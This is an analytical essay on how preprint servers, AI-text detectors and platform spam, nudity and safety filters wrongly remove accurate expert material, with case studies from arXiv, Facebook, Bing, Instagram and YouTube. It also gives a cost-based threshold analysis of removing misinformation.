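*SSRN and medRxiv Censor Counter-Narrative Science*, an article in Econ Journal Watch, presents accounts from three groups of authors who say that these servers censored their papers. The first is Prasad's group, so its account probably overlaps with the audit. The second is the economists Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke, and the third is Jay Bhattacharya and his co-authors. The article calls the papers "counter-narrative" because their findings tended to conflict with what outlets such as the New York Times promoted. The label describes the papers'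 conclusions, but a server could have rejected them for their methods. The article also directs scholars to a website where they can report similar experiences. Like the interviews with suppressed doctors, such reports can't show how often this happens.

### Limits on AI-assisted papers

Since 2025, servers have also received large numbers of papers written largely by AI. The engineering server engrXiv posted nearly 1,200 preprints that year, up from about 640 in 2024, and declined roughly half of its submissions, according to engrXiv's *wrap of 2025* (2025). The server blamed AI-generated papers that seemed coherent at a glance, and said its moderators had become more aggressive in response.

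Stricter moderation can reject more sound papers even as its precision improves. Suppose a server receives 1,000 sound papers a year and declines 20 of them, along with 100 worthless ones. Its precision, the share of declined papers that are worthless, is 83%. The next year, it receives the same number of sound papers but far more spam, and its stricter moderators decline 60 sound papers and 1,000 worthless ones. Precision rises to 94%, but the number of sound papers declined triples.

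In October 2025, arXiv restricted two types of computer science paper instead of trying to identify AI text. Review articles and position papers now need proof that a journal or conference has accepted them after peer review, The Decoder reported. Ordinary research papers are exempt. The rule is easy to apply consistently, but it rejects an accurate survey by a leading expert along with the filler, and that rejection is a policy error. The expert can post the survey after peer review, but this often takes half a year or more at a journal, and a survey of a fast-moving field may be out of date by then.

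arXiv's penalty for unchecked AI output, announced in May 2026, is more precise. Authors face a one-year ban if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a language model produced, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. Examples include references to papers that don't exist and leftover remarks from the model, such as an offer of a 200-word summary. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computing section, argued that such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper".

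Dietterich's argument goes too far on accuracy, since a paper with one leftover remark may still contain a correct result. It is stronger on care, because readers of a preprint have to rely on the authors to have checked it. The high standard of proof should prevent many false positives. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, found that research tools that retrieve real papers almost never invent references but do copy small errors from the databases they search. A wrong year or page number is therefore not good evidence that the cited paper doesn't exist, and a moderator or program that assumed otherwise could ban a careful author.

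Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, defended the ban in a comment quoted by the blog Economist Writing Every Day. He pointed out that outsiders don't see what the server rejects, and called some of it "really really egregious". He is in a good position to know, but outsiders can't check how many of the rejected papers were sound without seeing them.

On 1 October 2026, arXiv went further and limited every author to two new submissions a month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Avasthi (2026) points out in *arXiv Is Killing Itself So AI Doesn't Have To* that rejected papers count towards the limit. A wrongful rejection therefore also uses up half of an author's monthly allowance. Avasthi objects more broadly that the number of papers entering the scientific record now depends on how much time volunteers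 have rather than how much science people are doing.

The limit did not immediately reduce total submissions. arXiv received a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), though the number might have risen even more without the limit.

### Detectors of AI-written text

Software that estimates whether a machine wrote a text might seem an obvious solution. Many of these detectors measure perplexity, which is low when a language model finds the text easy to predict:

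Perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ log P(word | preceding words)]

If a language model gives every word in a text a probability of 1 in 20, the text's perplexity is 20. Language models tend to choose likely words, so low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text. But people who write in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and more standard phrases, which also lowers perplexity.

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly attributed 61% of the essays to AI, but they were nearly always right about essays by American eighth-graders. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average share attributed to AI fell to about 12%.

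Those detectors are now old, and short test essays differ from research papers, so 61% is not an estimate of the error rate at a preprint server today. Even a much better detector would make many mistakes at arXiv's scale. If arXiv received 30,000 human-written submissions a month, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce 300 false positives a month.

Even a perfect detector of AI-generated text could lead arXiv to reject papers that follow its rules, because arXiv allows authors to use AI if they report significant use and take responsibility for the result. For example, a Brazilian chemist who wrote a paper in Portuguese and had a language model translate it could follow every rule and still get a high score.

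SocArXiv, a server for the social sciences, has decided against relying on such software. In November 2025, it stopped accepting most papers about AI for about three months to relieve its moderators. SocArXiv knew that this human policy would produce some false positives. It still accepted some empirical research on AI in society case by case, and invited authors to appeal by email if it rejected such a paper.

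The permanent policy followed in March 2026. In *SocArXiv releases AI policy*, the server's director, Philip Cohen, wrote that its moderators insist on human judgement and "will not defer to automated systems". This protects authors from rejection on a detector's score alone, but a moderator could still mistake awkward English for machine writing. Cohen promised to try to be fair rather than perfectly consistent.

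### A correct proof signed by Claude

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its AI model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had been trying to solve for decades. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero subspace and the whole space. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

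A detector would be correct to label this paper machine-written, but a server that rejected it under a ban on machine-written papers would be making a policy error. The same ban could also let through a false proof written entirely by a person.

arXiv's rules would raise a different objection, because they do not allow authors to list a language model as an author. The reason is that somebody has to take responsibility for the contents, which is a reasonable requirement even for a correct paper. Anthropic's researchers could presumably meet it by signing the paper themselves and reporting Claude's role.

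Mathematics is unusual because software can check a formal proof without knowing who wrote it. A server could therefore post a machine-written theorem even if no moderator had time to follow the argument. Software cannot confirm that a clinical trial took place or that an interviewee said what a paper claims, so moderators in those fields still have to rely on signs such as real references and identifiable authors, which a careful fraudster can supply.

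## Technical and medical posts caught by spam and safety filters

Some filters remove accurate expert material without assessing whether it is true. Spam filters check for signs of abuse such as suspicious links, and nudity filters check for bare skin. Authors who lose posts to these filters therefore gain little by proving that their facts were right. In most of the cases below, the company eventually restored the material or admitted a mistake, which suggests that those removals were enforcement errors.

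### News links that Facebook treated as spam

On 17 March 2020, Facebook began removing links to news about the coronavirus pandemic. *Coronavirus Disrupts Social Media's First Line of Defense* (Matsakis and Martineau, 2020) lists The Atlantic, USA Today, the Times of Israel and BuzzFeed among the outlets whose links were removed en masse for supposedly breaking the spam rules. The science writer Steve Silberman complained that Facebook was flagging posts from good sources. He moderated a huge community group and was vetting medical information for it 15 hours a day, according to WBRZ's *Facebook acknowledges a bug is blocking coronavirus news* (2020).

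In this case, Facebook's vice-president for integrity, Guy Rosen, blamed "an automated system that removes links to abusive websites", in a statement quoted by An-Najah News. He said the system had also removed posts on other topics. Facebook restored the posts the same day, according to the Associated Press' *Facebook bug wrongly deleted authentic coronavirus news* (2020), but Rosen did not say how many.

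Facebook had just sent its human moderators home. Alex Stamos, its former security chief, guessed that the software was malfunctioning because fewer people were overseeing it, but the company denied any connection, according to BGR's *Facebook Fixed The Bug That Blocked Genuine Coronavirus Pandemic Articles* (2020). The timing lends his guess some support, but a faulty link filter can remove posts regardless of how many moderators are working.

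A link filter acts on a web address, so it treats a doctor's careful summary of an article the same way as a rant about it. One wrong entry in the filter can remove thousands of posts, and correcting it can restore them all, as with a fact-check copied to many posts.

### A Linux site and a climate article

In January 2025, Facebook blocked links to DistroWatch, a site that reviews versions of the free operating system Linux. DistroWatch said the block began on 19 January and accused Facebook of classifying Linux as malware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Facebook flags Linux topics as 'cybersecurity threats'*. Some readers said Facebook had locked or limited their accounts after they posted about Linux. DistroWatch appealed without success.

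On 28 January, after press coverage, Meta told PCMag that the enforcement was an error and that people could discuss Linux on its services. Fudzilla (2025) reported that Meta did not explain the cause, so automation is only suspected. One possible cause is that a site full of links to downloadable system software resembles one that distributes malware.

A year earlier, Facebook had wrongly flagged a climate change article in the Kansas Reflector, a local news site, as a security risk. It then blocked the domains of other news sites that had published the article. The Reflector suspected deliberate censorship because it had recently criticised Meta, but later concluded that an automated system had probably made the mistake. Techdirt's *Kansas Reflector Mostly Admits That Meta’s Blocking Of Their Site Wasn’t Deliberate* argues that even Meta may be unable to say what triggered the block, because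 such systems combine many signals whose weights keep changing.

Suppose a filter adds three points for each of four signals: many links on the page, an unusual posting time, a sudden burst of sharing, and outdated software on the site. It blocks any page that scores 10 or more. A page with all four signals scores 12 and is blocked, but with only three it would score 9 and pass. No single signal was enough to cause the block, so an editor who asks what was wrong with the article will not get a useful answer.

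This may make it hard for a company to explain why it blocked a site, but it doesn't prevent the company from notifying the site or checking a complaint promptly. A reviewer can see that an article about the climate is harmless without knowing how the filter scored it.

### Technical sites missing from Bing

Search engines also filter out spam, and they may do so without notifying a site's owner. In 2023, Techdirt disappeared from Bing and from DuckDuckGo, which relies on Bing's index. Its editor, Mike Masnick, learned of this only when someone told him that DuckDuckGo showed no results for the site. Bing displayed a message that "some results have been removed" but gave no reason, according to a post by Masnick quoted in The New Leaf Journal's *Techdirt blocked or de-indexed by Bing*.

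The site stayed missing for about five months. Microsoft and DuckDuckGo refused to comment, and Techdirt presumes a classifier made a mistake. Nobody has confirmed this, but it is hard to see what rule a long-running technology policy blog would have broken.

Several software developers had similar experiences. In *My website disappeared from Bing and DuckDuckGo*, Squires (2022) describes checking a programming blog's settings three times without finding a fault. Google still listed the blog. Bing's support staff apparently said that it violated the search engine's guidelines. About a month after their reply, the blog reappeared without explanation, along with the site of another developer, Jeff Johnson. In the follow-up, *My website disappeared from Bing and DuckDuckGo part 2*, Squires notes that the blog's templates had not changed significantly in years. If so, the most likely explanation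 is a change in Bing's software or settings.

Comparing search engines helps a site owner spot a removal only if the site is completely missing from one of them. Pixel Envy's *What the Hell Is Going on With Bing's Search Results?* cites several counts of Techdirt pages, including 200 on the small search engine Gigablast, 2,000 on Yandex and 54,700 on Google. Because counts vary this much, an owner can't tell whether a low one means that a filter removed some pages or that the search engine never indexed them.

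These cases come from people who know how search engines work and have blogs where they can complain. A retired chemist whose teaching site disappeared from Bing might just assume that fewer people were interested.

### A breast cancer campaign in Brazil

In October 2020, a classifier trained to detect nudity removed an Instagram post about breast cancer symptoms. A user in Brazil had uploaded the pink image for "Pink October", an international breast cancer campaign. It contained eight photographs of symptoms with labels such as "ripples" and "wounds", and five of the photographs showed uncovered female nipples.

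The rules that applied to the post explicitly allowed nipples in images that raise awareness of breast cancer. According to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, the automated systems failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese at the top of the image. Facebook confirmed that detection and removal were entirely automated.

The user appealed, but Facebook restored the post only in December, after the Board chose the case. By then the October campaign was over. The removal notice also cited Instagram's guidelines, which did not mention the exception for breast cancer awareness. Someone who read them could easily have concluded that the post broke the rules and that an appeal was pointless.

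Facebook asked the Board to drop the case because it had already restored the post. It also argued that the Board should consider whether the decision was right, not whether software or a person had made it. The result for a single post is the same either way, but a classifier that can't read Portuguese labels will make the same mistake on other Brazilian campaign images, even after Facebook restores one of them.

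The Board asked for better detection of text in images, and Meta introduced improvements in July 2021. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that these changes helped send 2,500 more items to human reviewers, instead of removing them, between 25 February and 27 March 2023. The Board later quoted a Meta figure of 1,000 items between 21 March and 18 April. Both figures could be right, since the two periods overlap by only a week.

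Meta did not report how many of these items its reviewers then approved, so the number of rescued posts is unknown. The figures also don't show how many similar posts the software still removed. The improvement worked well if the software sent 2,500 items to reviewers and wrongly removed another 250, but most of the problem remained if it wrongly removed another 25,000. Measuring in October, when people post the most campaign images, would also have been a harder test.

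Mistakes continued. The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) describes 15 posts from October and November 2024, by users in 11 countries, that Meta removed under its nudity rule. Six contained illustrations of symptoms, five showed mastectomy scars and nipple tattoos, and four told personal stories. Meta restored all 15 once the Board raised them, and acknowledged in *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle* (2025) that the removals were errors.

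Some of these posts carried hashtags such as #breastcancer, which software can read far more easily than words inside a picture, so a failure to read the text can't explain those mistakes. The Board doesn't say whether software or people made the original decisions on these 15 posts, so they may not have been automated.

The Board had also recommended that Meta regularly check a representative sample of its automated removals and let people appeal to a human when it removes their posts under the nudity rule. The first recommendation would have measured the error rate without relying on user complaints, but in the Board's view Meta never addressed it. Meta declined the second because human reviewers already handle most nudity appeals, except when it lacks capacity. Those exceptions matter most to campaigns, which may end before a delayed review takes place.

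Meta has removed other health education posts under the same rule. The Board has dealt with posts about ovulation and checking for testicular cancer, as well as the one described in Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Breast Self Exam* (2024). The testicular cancer case shows that Meta's stricter treatment of women's nipples is only part of the problem. Rules on restricted goods can also catch health advice, since a dosage guide and an advertisement may name the same drug. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 65 of the 100 restricted-goods removals it examined, but that figure doesn't show how many of them concerned health advice.

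### Computing and security lessons on YouTube

YouTube's *Harmful or dangerous content policy* bans material that encourages dangerous or illegal activities that risk serious physical harm or death. YouTube may make exceptions for educational or scientific material. The policy also covers digital conduct such as getting paid software or films without permission, and this part affects many technical teachers.

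In June 2025, YouTube removed Jeff Geerling's tutorial on playing a personal media collection on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. In *Self-hosting your own media considered harmful (updated)*, Geerling (2025) says the video had been online for more than a year and had over a million views, and that he had deliberately kept piracy tools out of it. YouTube nevertheless cited its ban on explaining how to get unauthorised access to paid media.

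YouTube rejected the appeal, then restored the video a day later, after Geerling complained publicly. Geerling suspects that software rejected the appeal and a person reversed the decision, but YouTube did not confirm this. Earlier, in October 2024, YouTube had issued a strike against another of Geerling's videos, about installing media software, which had been online for more than two years. YouTube granted that appeal within an hour.

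Both videos had been available for a long time before YouTube removed them, so a platform that measured errors only among new uploads would miss such removals.

Later in 2025, YouTube took down two videos from the channel CyberCPU Tech about installing Windows 11 without meeting some of Microsoft's account and hardware requirements. YouTube said in its notice that the content risked "serious physical harm or death", according to Tom's Hardware's *Windows 11 videos demonstrating account and hardware requirements bypass purged from YouTube*. It rejected one appeal after 45 minutes and the other after five. It's FOSS's *YouTube Goes Bonkers, Removes Windows 11 Bypass Tutorials* reported that YouTube eventually restored both videos and said its "initial actions" were not automated.

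It's FOSS still treats the episode as an example of automated moderation, because no sensible person would think that a Windows tutorial could kill someone. But the phrase about death is the policy's opening line. A human reviewer might have chosen this policy by mistake, thinking the videos helped people get around software restrictions, and the line would then have appeared in the notice automatically. YouTube's phrase "initial actions" is also vague, since it could refer to the removals, the rejected appeals or both.

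Two other channels with similar videos were still waiting for theirs to be restored when Low End Mac published *YouTube restores CyberCPU Tech's videos but not for Greg Hrutkay or Britec09* (2025). YouTube seems to have handled these tutorials one channel at a time, whereas Facebook could restore thousands of posts by correcting one link.

Security teachers are in a more difficult position because they have to show how attacks work to explain how to stop them. In November 2025, YouTube removed a video by the researcher Eric Parker analysing a rootkit, a malicious program that hides itself on a computer. Botcrawl's *YouTube channel termination wave* (2025) describes the video as educational and quotes Parker's complaint that YouTube removes one of these videos "for no good reason roughly every 90 days". Botcrawl's report doesn't establish whether software made the decision, and the assessment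 of the video comes from Botcrawl and Parker.

Parker's schedule is damaging because strikes last for 90 days. According to YouTube, one strike stops a channel from posting for a week, a second stops it for two weeks, and YouTube terminates a channel that gets three within 90 days. If a channel received wrongful strikes at random, averaging one every 90 days, it would have about an 8% chance of getting three or more in any given 90-day period.

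In early 2018, YouTube closed ChemPlayer, a channel run by anonymous chemists, after strikes on two videos about chemical synthesis and one about making a chocolate cake, Chemistry World reported. In 2019, YouTube added hacking tutorials to its examples of banned material, then admitted that it had wrongly taken action against a channel that taught computer security, according to Robertson's *YouTube’s ‘instructional hacking’ ban threatens computer security teachers*.

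The cake strike looks like a plain mistake, but the strikes on the chemistry videos are harder to judge, because instructions can be dangerous when they are accurate. Martyn Poliakoff, a chemist well known for his own educational videos, told the magazine that there was no excuse for showing things that might encourage dangerous experiments. Someone would have to watch the videos to decide whether they taught chemistry or mainly supplied a recipe, and YouTube did not explain how it had decided.

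### YouTube's defence of its appeals

In November 2025, after many creators had complained about channel terminations, YouTube reviewed hundreds of their social media posts and the channels concerned. It upheld the vast majority of the terminations, overturned "only a handful" and found no bugs, according to PPC Land's *YouTube addresses creator concerns on content moderation and appeals* (2025). Many of the channels had posted videos that were mass-produced or copied from other people.

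YouTube's review of closed channels is a reason not to treat every public complaint as an error. But it doesn't measure mistakes on technical teaching, because YouTube was checking its own decisions and did not report technical teaching channels separately. Geerling and CyberCPU Tech had also lost individual videos, not whole channels.

PPC Land's *YouTube CEO defends AI moderation as creators lose channels overnight* reported that YouTube insisted people review appeals manually, but creators described rejections within minutes. A fast rejection doesn't prove that no human was involved, since a reviewer might glance at the title and a few frames. But a review that brief would be a poor way to decide whether a 20-minute lesson had an educational purpose.

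Even a low error rate could affect many people. YouTube terminated roughly 12 million channels in 2025, mostly for spam and other deceptive or repetitive content, according to Creator Handbook's *YouTube addresses AI moderation concerns after reporting 12 million channel terminations*. If one in 1,000 of those terminations was wrong, YouTube removed 12,000 channels by mistake.

### Why spam errors are the hardest to count

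On YouTube, human reviewers normally check a user-flagged video before removing it, partly to protect educational and scientific material. YouTube's software removes spam without that check, so it can remove a lecture that resembles spam before anyone considers whether the exception for science applies.

The author may not hear about the removal either. The Digital Services Act exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content" from the duty to give the author reasons (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). Meta's *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications* cites that exemption and says the company may not notify people about high-volume violations such as spam and phishing.

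The exemption is practical because a spammer who learned exactly which posts a filter had caught could adjust the next batch, and notices to millions of fake accounts would help nobody else. A researcher who sends the same preprint link to 30 groups is not a deceptive advertiser, so the law still entitles them to a reason. But if the platform's software mistakes the posts for spam, the platform will treat them as exempt and the researcher may never get an explanation.

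People who discover that a filter caught their post have little evidence with which to challenge it. A published trial can help a doctor answer an accusation of misinformation, but it can't prove that an account's behaviour is innocent, and the platform keeps the signals it uses secret. The German civil rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte argues in its complaint about Facebook, *Beschwerde Moderationsentscheidungen gegen Facebook Art. 17 und 24 DSA* (2025), that users can hardly contest a mistaken decision without enough information. Appealing can be even harder for people who lose a whole account. Michael McConnell, a member of the Oversight Board, wrote in 2026 that people with disabled accounts often can't appeal or find the process "opaque, impractical or unavailable", according to Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026).

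When users receive fewer notices and have weaker grounds for appeal, fewer mistakes appear in the statistics. YouTube's main estimate of how many views go to videos that break its rules also omits spam, and it would not measure wrongful removals even if it included spam. Google says that YouTube's appeals total has counted only appeals over removed videos since 2020. That seems to exclude appeals over closed channels, although closing a channel removes every lecture on it.

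Meta publishes how much spam it restores, but those figures cover both mistaken and correct removals. For example, if someone hacked a university's website and used it to spread malware, Facebook would be right to remove links to the papers there and to restore them once the university had repaired the site. Meta's *Restored content* therefore warns that a restored post was not necessarily removed by mistake, and says restorations after correct removals are particularly common with spam.

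Meta also restores many posts without an appeal, as it did in March 2020. Those restorations don't count as successful appeals, so a fault that removed a million accurate posts for a day could leave the overturn rate unchanged. None of these figures include sites that disappear from a search engine, as Techdirt did.

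## Weighing wrongful removals against missed misinformation

Even a company that knew its error rates exactly would have to decide how many accurate posts it was willing to remove to stop one dangerous one. A simple method from decision theory is to assign a number to the harm from each kind of mistake and calculate the removal threshold from the two numbers.

### A threshold based on two costs

Let p be the probability that a post breaks the rule, C1 the cost of removing an acceptable post, and C2 the cost of leaving up a violation. If the platform removes the post, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. If it leaves the post up, the expected cost is p × C2. Removal is the cheaper option when (1 − p) × C1 < p × C2, which rearranges to:

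p > C1 ÷ (C1 + C2)

Only the ratio of the costs matters, so nobody has to express them in money.

Suppose a post seems to recommend drinking bleach to cure an infection. Removing a harmless post by mistake, such as a joke about bleach, does 1 unit of harm, and missing a sincere recommendation does 19, because someone could be poisoned. The threshold for removal is 1 ÷ (1 + 19), or 5%. Now suppose a post reports a disputed study of a vaccine side effect. A wrongful removal does 4 units of harm, because doctors may miss a real warning, and a miss does 1, because other researchers will probably rebut the study. The threshold is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80%. A post with a 50% chance of being a violation should therefore come down if it is about bleach and stay up if it reports the study.

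A low removal threshold can be the right choice even when most removals are wrong. Suppose a wrongful removal does one unit of harm and a missed violation does 19. If 1,000 posts about bleach each have a 10% chance of being a violation, removing them all would do about 900 units of harm, because about 900 of the removals would be wrong. Leaving them up would do about 1,900 (100 × 19). Low precision alone therefore doesn't show that a company set its filter badly.

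The calculation needs the true probability that a post is a violation, and a classifier's score may differ from it. Detectors that react to vocabulary give experts' posts inflated scores. If only 30% of experts' posts with a score of 85% are violations, a filter set at 80% will remove all of those posts, even though they should stay up under the company's own weighting of the two errors.

### What the two costs leave out

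Nobody knows precisely how much harm each kind of error does. A company can use averages, but these may depend on rare outcomes. Suppose wrongly removing a study usually does 1 unit of harm but has a 5% chance of doing 200, because the study was the first warning of a serious side effect. The average harm is then about 11 units. If missing a piece of misinformation does 5 units of harm, the threshold for removal is a 69% probability of misinformation. Ignoring the rare case would lower the threshold to 17%. If the chance of the rare case is 0.5% instead of 5%, the threshold is 29%. Reasonable people could easily disagree about that chance, and there is little data to settle it.

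The harms also fall on different people. A researcher loses an audience, a patient takes a useless drug, and the company mostly suffers bad publicity, which is more likely after a poisoning than after the quiet removal of an accurate post. The harms also differ between countries. In its 2022 request to the Oversight Board, Meta wrote that 80% of people in high-income countries had received at least one vaccine dose, compared with 13% in low-income countries, according to the Board's *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation*. If a missed false claim does 19 times as much harm as a wrongful removal in one country and three times as much in another, the right removal thresholds are 5% and 25%, respectively. Meta insisted on a single global policy, arguing that local rules would confuse users and increase errors.

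A more basic problem is that the formula covers one post at a time, while a ban applies to every post that makes the banned claim. If ten doctors report the same side effect and a platform removes one report, colleagues can still read the other nine. If it removes all ten, nobody on the platform may notice the pattern. The last removal does much more harm than the first, so a company should estimate C1 for the whole ban.

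The estimate of p, the probability that a post is false, should account for the chance that the health authority behind the ban is wrong. When a platform bases p on the authority's position and removes posts that challenge that position, p stays high partly because the platform has hidden the evidence against the position.

### The Oversight Board's case for removal

The Board upheld the removal of false claims likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm for as long as the World Health Organization's emergency lasted. Its case is strongest on the harm missed misinformation can do. The disease was deadly and poorly understood, and the people most at risk from false claims included the elderly, people with weak immune systems and poor communities with few other sources of information.

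The Board used a test from human rights law that requires a restriction on speech to be the least intrusive measure that would achieve its aim, so it had to explain why milder measures would fail. Fact-checkers could not keep up, and Meta did not let them check politicians, who were prominent spreaders of misinformation. The fact-checkers' articles were often technical and usually sat outside the platform, so some users had to pay for extra data to read them. Demotion probably had the least effect on people who followed many accounts that shared misinformation, because their feeds contained plenty more of it. Meta's own research found no evidence that its general COVID-19 labels worked at scale.

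But the weakness of milder measures does not show that removal was effective. Experts reported to the Oversight Board that the amount of misinformation fell, but the Board complained that it lacked the data to judge Meta's policy properly. It also described its opinion as a compromise between members who disagreed, constrained by Meta's insistence on a global approach.

The Board treated the serious harm from missed misinformation as temporary, so it asked Meta to reassess each of the roughly 80 banned claims. It wanted Meta to publish a timetable for these reviews, such as every three or six months, let outsiders challenge individual claims, and check which claims had caused many wrongful removals. It also asked Meta to define "false" as false according to the best evidence available at the latest review.

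Such a review would have mattered most for the broadly worded bans. Meta's ban on the claim that social distancing "does not help prevent the spread of COVID-19" could apply to a careful study that found no benefit from one particular distancing rule. Its ban on the claim that distancing orders were a cover for installing 5G equipment carried less risk of removing legitimate research, since no serious researcher would make that claim.

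### The case against relying on removal

The Royal Society, the UK's national academy of science, advised governments and platforms not to rely on removing content to combat harmful scientific misinformation, according to the University of Oxford's *Royal Society cautions against online censorship of scientific misinformation*. The society's report, *The Online Information Environment*, recommended supporting independent fact-checking and a range of news media, monitoring new sources of misinformation, and teaching people throughout their lives how to judge information.

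This advice leaves room for some removals. Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist who worked on the report, said only that it did not call for removal "as a panacea". A platform could normally follow the Royal Society's advice and still remove a short list of dangerous claims in an emergency, as the Board recommended. The Society's remedies, such as lessons in judging information, also work too slowly to help someone who reads about a bleach cure today.

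Its better argument is that removal does not address people's reasons for sharing false claims, which its polling found to be complex, and may worsen distrust. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, another member of the working group, warned that limiting access to information would leave many citizens with "their worst suspicions confirmed".

Some critics argue that suppressing dissent delays the correction of official mistakes. Meta later reversed its bans on claims about the virus's origin and death rate, which supports their argument. If a platform enforced such bans perfectly, nobody could use that platform to argue that the bans were mistaken. The critics are right that contradicting current advice is poor evidence that a claim is worthless, because any correction of that advice would also contradict it.

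Nobody seems to have measured how long removals delay a correction. Researchers can still publish in journals and write to regulators when a platform deletes their posts. The delay would probably be longest for patients or local doctors who notice something odd and have no other way to find each other.

The evidence on trust is also limited and mixed. Some participants in the Board's consultations warned that inconsistent removals could reinforce conspiracy theories, while others said that misinformation undermined trust in scientists and health authorities. A company that counts lost trust among the harms of wrongful removals should therefore also count it among the harms of missed misinformation.

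### What removal achieved

*The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* (Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues, 2023) followed 216 public pages and 100 public groups that mainly discussed vaccines. Only administrators can post on a page, while any member can post in a group. Facebook began removing false claims about COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020 and extended the policy to all vaccines in February 2021.

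The researchers used a year of posts up to 15 November 2020 to forecast what would have happened without these policies, then compared the forecast with what people posted up to February 2022. They used pages and groups that supported vaccination as a comparison, since outside events should have affected those too. Engagement means likes, shares, comments and other reactions. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

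| | Posts, compared with forecast | Engagement, compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-vaccine pages | 51% lower (47% to 55% lower) | 27% lower (72% lower to 90% higher) |
| Pro-vaccine pages | 28% lower (24% to 33% lower) | 22% lower (12% to 31% lower) |
| Anti-vaccine groups | 68% lower (62% to 73% lower) | 33% higher (5% to 69% higher) |
| Pro-vaccine groups | 15% higher (8% lower to 45% higher) | 9% higher (3% lower to 23% higher) |

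Anti-vaccine posts fell sharply, but the researchers could not detect a fall in engagement with them. This does not show that removal had no effect, because the interval for anti-vaccine pages is wide enough to include a very large drop. The vaccines also became available just as the policy began, so engagement might have risen even more if Facebook had removed nothing. Comparing anti-vaccine pages with pro-vaccine pages helps account for this, but the same comparison is less reliable for groups because the sample included only eight pro-vaccine ones.

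The study's data also suggest some false positives. By February 2022, 12 of the 102 pro-vaccine pages and three of the eight pro-vaccine groups had been removed, compared with 37 of 114 anti-vaccine pages and 28 of 92 anti-vaccine groups. Some of the pro-vaccine pages and groups may have broken unrelated rules, so their removals are not confirmed mistakes.

The anti-vaccine posts that remained became more extreme in some respects. On anti-vaccine pages, the odds that a post alleged severe reactions to COVID-19 vaccines were 41% above the forecast. Links to BitChute, Rumble and Gab, where people could share material that larger platforms removed, nearly tripled on pages and more than tripled in groups. Broniatowski and colleagues argue that Facebook's design gave people many routes to the same material, so they could still reach it after some routes were closed.

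A later study examined Twitter, which announced its removal policy in December 2020 and added its five-strike system in March 2021. In *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 400 million tweets from over 6.7 million accounts, sorting the accounts into 25 communities by who retweeted whom. Under both policies, the most prominent American vaccine sceptics produced a smaller share of tweets than forecast. But under the five-strike system, their tweets got 40% more retweets per follower than forecast. Sceptical communities as a whole produced roughly 25% of the tweets in the sample before the policies and about 60% by the end of 2022.

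Removals may not have caused that growth. Many supporters may have stopped tweeting about vaccines once they had been vaccinated, which would have raised the sceptics' share even if sceptics tweeted no more than before. The researchers avoid causal language because their forecasts assume that events such as the vaccine rollout affected all communities equally. They also cite an earlier study that found misinformation fell after Twitter suddenly removed 70,000 accounts in January 2021, though it did not examine long-term effects.

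These results matter for the threshold because the original formula assumes that removal prevents all the harm. If removal prevents only a share e, the rest of the harm, p × (1 − e) × C2, happens anyway. The platform should then remove a post only if:

p > C1 ÷ (C1 + e × C2)

With the invented costs from the two examples, the thresholds become:

| Share of harm that removal prevents | Bleach cure | Disputed study |
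|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 80% |
| 50% | 10% | 89% |
| 10% | 34% | 98% |

The studies of Facebook and Twitter can't be used to estimate e, because neither measured how many people refused a vaccine or fell ill as a result of what they read. The value probably also differs by subject. People who seek out anti-vaccine material can find more of it elsewhere, but someone who comes across a bleach cure by chance may never look for another. Removing bleach cures may therefore prevent more harm than removing anti-vaccine material, and the case for removing them was already stronger.

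### Labels and demotion

Using a milder measure than removal justifies a lower confidence threshold only if it reduces the damage from wrong decisions by a larger proportion than it reduces the benefit of correct ones. If a label does a tenth as much damage as a removal when it is wrong and prevents a tenth as much harm when it is right, the threshold stays the same.

Meta's general COVID-19 labels did little damage but also seem to have had little benefit. In the experiment that led Meta to scale them back, one group saw the labels without limit, one saw each label at most once every three days, one at most once every 30 days, and one saw no labels. Misinformation did not become significantly more common when people saw fewer labels or none. The 30-day group clicked through to official information at the highest rate and spent the longest looking at the labels, so Meta adopted that limit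 in December 2022 and later dropped the labels altogether.

Meta also told the Oversight Board that the labels had no detectable effect on whether people read, created or reshared misinformation that fact-checkers had rated. The Board's account doesn't give group sizes or the margin of error, so a small benefit is possible. Users had also been seeing these labels for a long time, and the labels might have been more useful in early 2020, when reliable information was scarce.

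The experiment provides little evidence about warnings on specific false posts. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a review that found such warnings can reduce both belief in false claims and sharing of them. It also cites an experiment in which labelling some false headlines made people more likely to believe unlabelled ones, and others in which fact-checks and media literacy lessons lowered the credibility of accurate information as well as false information. A warning on one post can therefore reduce readers' trust in an accurate post, even if the accurate post is never labelled.

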